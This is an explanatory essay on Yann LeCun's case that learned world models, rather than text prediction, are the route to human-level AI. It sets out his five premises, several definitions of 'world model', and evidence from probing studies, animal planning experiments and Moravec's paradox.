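# The argument that world models rather than language prediction lead to general intelligence

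## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Systems built on these networks, such as ChatGPT and Claude, write programs and pass professional examinations. Much of the AI industry expects further development of such systems to produce human-level intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do what people can, including physical tasks. Some prominent researchers disagree. The best known is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. LeCun holds that text prediction will not lead to human-level intelligence, but that a learned world model could. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action.

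Many people call the goal "artificial general intelligence". LeCun avoids the phrase because he thinks human intelligence is not general. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that evolution specialised human intelligence for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess.

### How developers train a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and fix a vocabulary of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure then looks at which token really came next and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, of which there are billions) so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …,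 xₙ, the procedure minimises

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

a sum that is small only if the network gave a high probability to each token that in fact occurred. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. To write, the model predicts a distribution over the next token, a program picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. A model that works this way is autoregressive.

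LeCun supports learning by prediction, but he disagrees with the language-model companies about what a network should predict and in what form. He advocated self-supervised learning for years and spent at least ten of them trying to make it work on video, hoping that a network trained to predict what happens next on screen would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple method worked so well on text.

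Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it further to make the products people use. Experts write good answers to sample questions, and developers train the model on those. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more probable. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead of a human rater. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. LeCun argues that training on experts' answers always leaves a long tail of prompts the model isn't prepared for, on which a system that looked brilliant can suddenly look stupid.

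Developers cut a picture into small squares and convert each square into a list of numbers in the same form as the list that represents a word, so one network can process both. The model uses tools through ordinary software. When it writes a search query or a piece of code, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. A system that repeats this over many steps to carry out a task is called an agent.

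### The five premises

LeCun's case has five parts, all of which appear in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture he gave at Harvard.

1. Human-level intelligence requires a model that predicts the effects of actions and that a system can use to plan.
2. A system must learn this model from rich sensory data, because text carries too little of what the model has to contain.
3. Networks trained to predict text do not acquire such a model.
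4. Generating output token by token has faults that scale does not cure.
5. Generating sensory data in full detail does not help either. Prediction has to work on abstract representations, which leave the unpredictable detail out.

LeCun defends premise 1 by arguing that someone in an unfamiliar situation can imagine several courses of action, predict where each would lead and choose the one that ends nearest the goal. His example in the Harvard slides is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The traveller first makes a coarse plan (get to the airport, catch a plane) and only then works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. A system that cannot predict outcomes instead needs training for each kind of situation. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience that almost none of today's AI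 agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

LeCun supports premise 2 by estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as there are in all the text on the internet. He adds that most of what people and animals know is not verbal.

Premise 3 has a stronger and a weaker version, which take different evidence to refute. In an undated newsletter, Quartz summarised the critics' position as the claim that language models have no internal representation of how reality works. LeCun's own wording is usually weaker. In the 2024 slides, he credits language models with a "limited world model". After he spoke in Seoul in October 2026, Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reported him as saying that they capture the knowledge in text, images and video well but lack a *reliable*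 understanding of physical cause and effect. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, used the same qualifier. An implicit world model is a representation of some domain's state or rules that a network forms without being trained to. One convincing example would refute the absolute version of the premise but not the claim about reliability.

Premise 4 combines three complaints. The first is that errors accumulate. If each token has a fixed chance e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second is that the network performs the same number of computational steps for each token, however hard the question is. The third is that the network does not search, meaning that it does not compare candidate answers against a measure of success before choosing one.

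Premise 5 is the most technical, and LeCun disagrees with many other supporters of world models about it. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every possible next token a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. In a talk in Paris in July 2026, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he gave the example of a camera that pans across a room. The earlier frames don't show what will come into view, so a network trained to predict the pixels produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of a JEPA converts the input into a representation that omits some of the detail, and another part predicts the representation of what comes next. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature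 and amount, without using the positions of its molecules. A JEPA can make prediction trivially easy by giving every input the same representation. Researchers call this collapse, and the training method has to prevent it.

If the first three premises are true, a network trained only to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, even if the other two are false. The objection to token-by-token generation is a separate argument, and would count against an autoregressive model even if text contained all the necessary information. The objection to generating full detail answers the obvious reply that the same method could be trained on video.

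### Four things that "LLM" may name

Much of the public argument goes wrong because people use "LLM" for systems that differ in the properties the premises are about. The term can mean a text-only predictor, a multimodal predictor that also handles images or sound, a reasoning model, or an agent with tools.

The premises best fit a system that only predicts text, which LeCun calls a "pure LLM" when he wants to be exact. But the leading systems of 2026 are not text-only predictors, so a proof that text-only prediction fails would have little bearing on them.

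The objection that text carries too little information doesn't apply directly to multimodal predictors, because photographs and video are sensory data. LeCun replies that images turned into tokens and mixed with text still leave out most of what makes the physical world work, and he relies on premise 5 to support this. But that premise is about systems that generate images or video. A model that takes in images and writes only text never has to predict a pixel, so the objection to it needs a separate argument.

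Reasoning models challenge premise 4. A chain of thought lets the network use more computation on harder questions, and some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. LeCun concedes that these systems are "no longer pure LLMs" and that they do search, in what he calls a very primitive form. He still objects that they search through strings of tokens when they should search through abstract representations.

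An agent with tools can run its code, read the error message and try again, so an early wrong token doesn't necessarily ruin the result. LeCun's objection to agents is based on premise 1. He argues that trying an action to see what happens can't replace predicting its outcome, especially when the action can't be undone.

LeCun's own list of the models' failings has shortened as these additions arrived. In March 2024 he said autoregressive models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators, among other things. In Seoul two and a half years later, Jo reports, he noted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but that robots do not manage the household tasks a ten-year-old can do without training. He made the same contrast on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann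 hypothesis produced with Claude and Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that there is still no car that drives itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, which is true and close to LeCun's own point about where common sense comes from.

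### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept some of the premises draw at least three different conclusions from them, and LeCun has voiced all three.

The mildest version of the argument is that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun says this in an interview clip of unknown date, which IT之家 covered on 30 November 2026 in a Chinese news report, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A developer of multimodal models could accept this claim without changing their approach.

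A stronger conclusion is that scaling up present designs is not enough, even when they include images, reinforcement learning and tools. LeCun told Manyika that the field first needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". This is the claim that bears on the industry's plans, and it can be true even if language models are useful and form part of the eventual system.

The strongest conclusion is that language models are a dead end. The 2024 slides come close to it, saying that autoregressive models "are doomed", cannot approach human-level intelligence, and make errors that are not fixable without a major redesign. In April 2026 Brown University summed up his view in its own words as "essentially a dead end", but the remark it quotes is narrower, that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence is "complete BS". Two months later, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he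 allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", as Observer reported, which is weaker than calling them a dead end. He seems to hold the middle conclusion and to save the strongest one for lectures.

### Who holds which position

In 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote an essay on the limits of language as a source of knowledge. The essay criticized systems trained on language alone, so it fits the mildest of the three conclusions. LeCun set out his alternative the same year in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

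Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argues that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. She shares LeCun's view that language is too narrow a base. Her company, World Labs, sells Marble, which generates explorable 3D environments from text prompts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 also generates virtual worlds, in which AI agents can practise. Both rely on generating scenes in detail, which is the wrong approach according to premise 5.

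Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to language models for different reasons. He argues that they have no goals of their own and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. He and LeCun both oppose the language-model companies' approach, but they disagree widely on the remedy. In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, and using reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

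Hinton (LeCun's fellow laureate), Ilya Sutskever (a co-founder of OpenAI) and Adam Brown (a physicist at Google DeepMind) disagree with LeCun, mainly about premise 3. Sutskever argues that text is a product of the world, so a network that predicts text well enough must come to model whatever produced it. Someone can believe this and still doubt that scale alone will be enough.

Both camps have a financial interest in whether the argument persuades people. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years there, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris to build world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer, from investors who include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Other companies have invested far larger sums in language models. LeCun was already making the argument, however, while he worked for Meta, which builds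 language models.

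## What is meant by a world model

AMI Labs, World Labs and Google DeepMind are each building something different that they call a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use the phrase for predictors of how a system changes, video generators and learned simulators. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about.

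Four meanings of "world model" matter for LeCun's argument: a predictor of what an action will do, a network's internal representation of the present state, a generator of video or scenes, and the causal understanding that cognitive scientists study. A system can have one of these without the others. Much of the dispute over language models comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

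### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun uses the action-conditioned sense. If s[t] is the state of the world at time t and a[t] is a proposed action, the model computes

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

He calls this a causal model because it predicts the result of an intervention, not just what usually comes next. A system that has only observed the weather could learn that storms follow a falling barometer reading. An action-conditioned model also has to predict that pushing the needle down by hand will not cause a storm.

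The idea is much older than the current argument. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Control engineers have planned with such models for decades. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun gives the example of rocket trajectories, which have been computed this way since the early 1960s. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, an agent learned the model from its own experience and then practised on the model's predictions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) helped popularize the phrase. Their network compressed the frames of a video game and predicted the next compressed frame from the player's action.

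In *World Models*, the slides for his lecture at Brown, LeCun (2026) says that a world model should be a predictor that works in an abstract representation space, not a world simulator, a digital twin or a video generator. In 2022 he described the world model as a kind of simulator of the relevant aspects of the world, so he seems to object to the level of detail rather than to simulation itself.

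His other requirement is a latent variable, z, which stands for whatever the model cannot know:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t], z[t]).

Each value of z gives a different possible future. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who may need to anticipate what nearby cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. In LeCun's scheme, z represents the uncertainty about the cars, while the abstract representation omits the leaves. A planner can then try several values of z and choose actions that do well on average, or in the worst case. With three possible values at each step, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible futures after ten steps, so the planner has to discard most of them early.

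### LeCun's 2022 design

A world model only makes predictions. It has no goals and doesn't choose actions, so LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, places it inside a complete agent. He calls the document a position paper and claims no priority for its ideas, saying that others had already formulated almost all of them.

The agent has a perception module, which estimates the current state from sensor data, and an actor, which proposes actions. A cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" in each state by adding two numbers. The first is the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage or a low battery and is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it. The second is an estimate of future intrinsic cost, made by a trained network called the critic. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

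To decide what to do, the agent goes through seven steps:

1. Perception estimates the present state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1], …, a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the cost of those states, F = Σ C(s[t]).
5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F, and the agent repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has found a cheap plan.
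6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and then observes the world again and replans.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, which later serve to train the critic.

Step 5 is planning by optimisation. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. The actor can then improve a plan by small adjustments, much as training improves a network, but only the plan changes and the network stays fixed. If a small change in an action can make the cost jump, the agent needs another method, such as searching a tree of possible actions. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs from the classical one mainly in that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

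Planning like this is slow, so the design also includes a reactive mode, in which a policy goes straight from a state to an action. The agent can train the policy to imitate its own successful plans, so that a skill that once took planning becomes automatic. In his 2026 slides, LeCun classifies agents built on language models as reactive. This fairly describes how developers assemble many of them, but only experiments can show whether the network inside has learned to predict consequences while computing its output.

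### From New York to Paris

LeCun uses the example of a trip to Paris to explain why he thinks one level of prediction is not enough. The top level of planning minimises the distance to Paris. The first step of that coarse plan is to get to the airport, so the level below minimises the distance to the airport. Its plan sets goals for the next level in the same way. Getting to the street requires reaching the lift, which requires standing up from a chair, and so on down to controlling muscles millisecond by millisecond.

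Nobody could plan the whole trip in muscle movements, because the computation would be enormous and the traveller doesn't yet know how long the taxi will take to come. So the upper levels predict far ahead in little detail, the lower levels predict a few seconds ahead in more detail, and the traveller plans the rest on the way. In the 2022 design, an "action" at an upper level is a condition that the level below has to bring about.

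This is the least finished part of the proposal. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels for itself. When Fridman asked whether a language model could write the plan, LeCun conceded that it could if it had trained on similar plans. He added that most people also learn such plans from others, and that someone who had never heard of aeroplanes probably couldn't work out the trip either. But he objected that the model could plan only down to the level of detail that words can describe, and no description in words tells you how to stand up from a chair.

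### A state that researchers can read inside a network

Researchers who look for world models inside language models usually use the term in a different sense, which Li and colleagues define precisely. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and drives the motors. If a simple calculation can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity, the network contains a world model of the room.

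Formally, let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into input (here, the camera), and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ simplifies the world to a position on the plan, and g reads the same position out of the network. Both have to be simple, because a complicated g could compute the position itself, and we would learn little about the network. In practice g is usually a linear probe, a classifier that only takes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.

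The definition still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This is hard to satisfy because counts of which words appear near each other already roughly encode facts such as which city is the capital of which country. A probe that finds these facts in a network may only have found what was already in the data. The model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to report the robot's position will obviously represent that position, so this representation is not emergent. The model is *causal* if changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in the way the model predicts. A *local* model works only for some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose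 system.

One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network produce favourable text, and fixing it at another made the text unfavourable. Later work has questioned how much the network normally relies on this neuron, but intervening in this way is the right kind of test.

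The definition deliberately leaves out actions. A network can represent where the pieces are on a board without being able to predict how a move would change their positions, so finding such a representation with a probe doesn't refute LeCun's claim about action-conditioned models. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models need not contain one by this definition.

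### Scene generators and causal models

Companies such as World Labs use "world model" to mean a system that produces an environment someone can look at or move around in. This sense can overlap with LeCun's. Genie 3 is action-conditioned, since it responds to a user's actions, but it predicts images. A system that only continues a video predicts what a camera would record and takes no actions as input.

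Cognitive scientists expect a world model to do more than predict well. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the term has no agreed definition and quotes several proposed ones. The most demanding, from Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, requires representations that preserve the structure of real entities, relations and processes, in an abstract and efficient form that supports behaviour. Another requires a model to preserve only the causal structure that the agent's tasks need, so a good model for a driver could be a poor one for a mechanic.

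*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates this kind of understanding with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Viewers infer that there is a pool below the frame, expect a splash, and know what would have happened if the pool had been empty. A video generator might produce the splash without being able to work out what would happen with an empty pool.

### Hard cases

A program could play noughts and crosses using a table that lists the resulting board for every sequence of moves. There are fewer than a million sequences, so the table is easy to build, and its predictions are always correct. If a world model is anything that correctly predicts the next state from the moves, the table is one. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, which is partly why they define world models by what happens inside a system. The distinction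 matters in practice when a world is too large to list, because a table can't predict what happens in a situation it doesn't contain. Coping with new situations is the reason LeCun wants a world model.

An orrery is a clockwork model of the planets. Its parts correspond to real planets, and turning the handle shows where they will be on a future date. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell uses it as the standard for a representation that makes questions easy to answer. It also illustrates a point LeCun and Manyika discuss, that choosing a good representation can solve most of a problem. For example, some planets appear to move backwards in the sky at times, which is puzzling until you put the Sun in the centre. But the only action an orrery takes as input is the turning of its handle. It can't predict what would happen if Jupiter vanished, because its gears reproduce the planets'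 motions but not the gravity that causes them.

A chess engine meets the action-conditioned definition. It stores the board, computes the result of any legal move, and searches for moves that lead to good positions, much as LeCun's agent does with its world model and cost. The opponent's reply corresponds to z. The engine also has a world model in the sense preferred by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he uses the term for explicit data structures, like the map and the inventory in a video game. Yet a chess engine is useless outside chess, so having a world model is not enough for human-level intelligence. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the system learning models of many unfamiliar situations without a programmer who supplies the rules.

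The case closest to the dispute over language models is a large set of local rules that usually gives the right answer, such as "unsupported objects fall" and "balloons rise at parties." Quanta Magazine compares what researchers find in language models to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which one man thinks he feels a snake, another a tree and another a rope. Mitchell calls such collections "bags of heuristics" and does not count them as strong evidence of abstract world models. They don't meet the cognitive scientists' definition because no single structure connects the rules. Under the other definitions, whether they count as world models is a matter of degree. Li and colleagues allow approximate matches and say that a network may use a genuine world model alongside brittle heuristics. Reliance on such rules would also explain LeCun's complaint that language models lack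 a *reliable* understanding of cause and effect, since the rules fail when two of them conflict or none applies.

Finally, consider someone who can describe cycling but can't cycle. They can predict that a rider who stops pedalling will slow down and topple over, so they have an action-conditioned model at the level of words. They lack the lower levels, which predict how a shift of weight will change the bicycle's lean in the next half second. LeCun is right that the description doesn't supply these. But being unable to cycle is weaker evidence of a gap in the world model than it seems, because riding may depend mostly on a practised policy, which his own design separates from the world model. A better test would be to ask the person to predict what a bicycle will do, and see how detailed the predictions can get before they fail.

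### Which definitions a text predictor could meet

A text-only predictor could acquire some of these models in principle. Zhu points out that text is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next token can also teach a network to predict outcomes. For example, continuing the sentence "She let go of the glass and it" is a simple case of action-conditioned prediction. A physicist's blog post, *LLMs are world models*, goes further and argues that language models already model a world, the world of written language. That is true, but it doesn't answer LeCun, whose premises are about the physical world.

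In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff test for a world model in the causal sense with a method from research on human reasoning. They ask language models to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, which requires distinguishing the parts that affect it from the parts that don't.

The table below describes a network that takes in and produces only text. A multimodal model could also represent things that are hard to put into words, and an agent's software could add the search and the cost function that a predictor alone lacks.

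| Sense of "world model" | Could a text predictor meet it? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next state from state and action | Yes, for states and actions that words can describe | Correct predictions for unusual actions in situations absent from the training text |
| LeCun's full version, with abstract prediction and planning by optimisation | Not alone; it would need added search and a cost function | Success on new tasks that disappears when the planner can't use the network's predictions |
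| Internal representation of a domain's state | Yes | A simple probe that works on the network but not on its input or output, and interventions that change behaviour as predicted |
| Generates video or scenes | No, except by writing code that draws them | Objects in the drawn scene that stay consistent as the viewpoint moves |
| Abstract causal model | Possibly, where text describes the causes | Correct answers about altered or unfamiliar systems, traced to one coherent internal structure |

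## Animal intelligence and Moravec's paradox

LeCun's case for the first premise relies heavily on animals. "Any house cat can plan complex actions," he writes in his Harvard slides. He uses such examples to argue both that intelligence doesn't need language and that AI developers started in the wrong place, since their machines passed exams before they could do housework. These claims need different evidence. One clever animal is enough to show that intelligence can exist without language, but it doesn't show that a machine can't become intelligent through language.

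### Planning in rats and crows

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats have a cognitive map, an internal representation of places that lets them find a route they have never taken. His best-known evidence is the sunburst maze of 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes how Tolman's team trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. The team then blocked the runway and opened 18 straight paths fanning out from the platform, one of which led close to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats they scored, 19 (36%) took that path, and nine took the next most popular one. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, not just a series of turns.

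Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that the subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the one they already knew. Some of the successes came from human volunteers who were following a visual cue. Tolman's maze had a lamp behind the food, but subjects in later versions rarely headed for the light, so nobody has a good explanation of why his rats did so well. His demonstration is therefore weak evidence that rats have a map, though a failure in one maze doesn't prove that they lack one.

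New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, provide better evidence of planning. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) taught crows to get food from a tube with a stick, from a collapsing platform with a stone and from a dispenser with a hook. The birds then learned a routine with the tube. They saw it baited, moved to another compartment, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and after another ten minutes could take the object back to the tube. In the test, the experimenters baited the platform or the dispenser instead, so the right object changed from trial to trial and the stick, which had earned the most food during the routine, was always wrong. The four crows tested chose correctly in nine, seven, seven and three trials out of ten, where guessing would average two. Five other crows had failed the training,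 so the result applies only to some crows. Such findings also don't always carry over between species. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, scrub jays hid food where they expected to get no breakfast, but an experiment with Canada jays did not reproduce the result.

Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, tested planning through sub-goals, the kind LeCun illustrates with the trip to Paris. In one task, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone from a tube and then drop the stone into a box to release meat, while ignoring another tool that wouldn't help. A screen hid each stage from the others. A harder version mixed in trials where the crow already had the right tool and had to skip the intermediate step. Four of eight birds learned to do this. Judging by the birds' names and ages, some took part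 in both studies, so the studies aren't independent evidence. A crow called Saturn solved the stick task in 20 out of 20 trials but failed the harder version. It seems to be the bird that scored three out of ten in the other study.

Passing such tests may not require a model of the future at all. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated two earlier studies, one of orangutans and bonobos and one of ravens, with a learner that only stores values. It keeps a value v for making a given response to a given stimulus, and a value w for the stimulus itself. When the response leads to a new stimulus, the learner changes both:

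Δv = a(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = b(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, w′ is the value the learner has already attached to it, and a and b set the speed of learning. Food has a high inborn value, so an apparatus that comes before food gains value, and so does picking up the tool that works on it. Eventually the learner takes the tool long before it can use it, without having imagined using it later. The learner's choices reproduced the main patterns in the animals' results.

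The crow experiment is harder to explain this way, because stored value would favour the stick. Boeckle and colleagues still can't entirely exclude associative learning. A crow that remembers seeing the platform might pick the stone because it has used the two together. The difference between association and planning matters to LeCun, whose design separates planning with a world model from a reactive policy. The crows show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need language, but they are weaker evidence that it needs a model to predict the effects of actions.

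Knowledge of objects is easier to demonstrate. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites experiments in which magic tricks and other seemingly impossible events surprised infants. A chart in LeCun's slides places milestones such as object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, within the first 14 months of life, when children have few words.

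### Thought without language in people

LeCun also appeals to the brain. He claims in the slides that autoregressive language models at best approximate Wernicke's and Broca's areas, regions long linked to understanding and producing speech, and he asks what will do the work of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan. He cites a paper by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues on the difference between language and thought. Evidence for that difference comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, some of whom can barely understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic or play chess.

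Most of these patients had used language for decades before their injury. Their cases show that an adult can reason without language, but leave open whether a child could learn to reason without it. We also can't infer what a network will learn from text from the division of labour in the brain. Human language areas work alongside other regions that can do the reasoning. A language model has no such regions to rely on, so training will push it to develop whatever helps it predict. Whether this includes anything like the functions of the prefrontal cortex is part of the dispute over premise 3.

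### Why exams came before housework

The claim that AI began in the wrong place draws on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement skills. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces the paradox to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already reason. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

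Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thinks that we aren't very good at it, but that we had nothing to compare ourselves with before computers.

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, based a similar view on the timing of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, while humans have existed in roughly their present form for 2.5 million years and have had writing for under 5,000. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He considered the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in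 which case AI researchers could skip the early stages. He answered that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair point against the hand-written symbol systems of 1990, but it has little bearing on networks that learn from text.

Neither roboticist drew LeCun's conclusion. Brooks thought a robot hardly needed an internal model, because the world "is its own best model" and the robot can look at it again. His robot Allen dodged people by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing it away. Moravec, by contrast, expected robots to need a world model, and forecast that in the 2020s they would rehearse tasks in simulation before acting. But he also expected a separate AI industry to perfect reasoning in the meantime, and engineers to combine the two in the 2030s. On that view, developers who started with exams were not mistaken, though they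 had done only half the work.

Moravec's paradox may be partly an illusion. According to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss these tasks and concentrate on those where people and machines differ, which makes the two seem to have opposite talents. Computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012.

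Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a more refined version of the evolutionary explanation. Basic communication is an ancient skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do, so age alone can't explain which skills are hard to automate. Erdil argues that a hard-to-automate skill must also have mattered enough to survival for evolution to keep improving it. Such skills vary little from person to person, and he thinks they look easy because we judge difficulty by how far the best people outdo the average. He predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before car repair or plumbing. Progress in mathematics since then fits this prediction. But computers can also check proofs, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that such immediate feedback, rather than evolutionary age, may determine where machines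 reason well.

Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, and this part of his account is closer to LeCun's position. If he is right, a system without that knowledge should reason badly. Models that prove theorems are evidence against his claim, unless they have absorbed enough of that knowledge from text and images.

### Dinner tables, cars and cats

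In 2024, LeCun was already comparing machines with a 17-year-old learning to drive, a house cat, and a ten-year-old who can learn in one go to clear a dinner table. The Next Web reports a similar list from his Paris talk. He gives no success rates, and his examples mix claims about what machines can do with claims about how quickly they learn.

The driving example is now weak evidence that machines lack an ability people have. No car can drive itself everywhere, but that is a very high standard, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes self-driving cars as already on the road and "much safer than human drivers". The example is much stronger as evidence that machines learn more slowly than people. Waymo, which develops driverless cars, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and teenagers learn to drive in far less time than that.

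Household robots are a better example of missing ability. In 1991, Moravec expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Moravec (1998) called their absence the one big exception to the success of his near-term forecasts. One reason for slow progress, according to Dupoux and colleagues, is that robots often learn a task from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements. This limits how many skills developers can add. No collection of recorded hand movements is comparable to the text on the internet. The gap may therefore come partly from a shortage of data, though LeCun could reply that a ten-year-old doesn't need that data. To measure the gap, researchers would need to put robots in unfamiliar kitchens and record how often they cleared the table and after how much practice. LeCun's comparison with a cat is harder to test because he doesn't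 specify which actions he has in mind.

### What evolution supplies

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 17 years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. Dupoux and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, accept that no animal starts life with a randomly connected network. Developers usually set a model's connections to random values before training, so pretraining has to stand in for evolution as well as childhood. The fair comparison is then between the 20 hours of practice and the short further training that adapts a pretrained model to a new task.

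But the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each could store at most 750 megabytes (Erdil's figure is 400). The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes at one byte each, which is over 100,000 times as much. Erdil concludes that genes can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but not the strength of each connection. This supports LeCun's argument, since animals must then learn most of the details from experience. But a short genetic instruction can have large effects. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants' preference for faces is a preference for a dark T shape on a white background, and this preference directs their attention to the people they will learn from.

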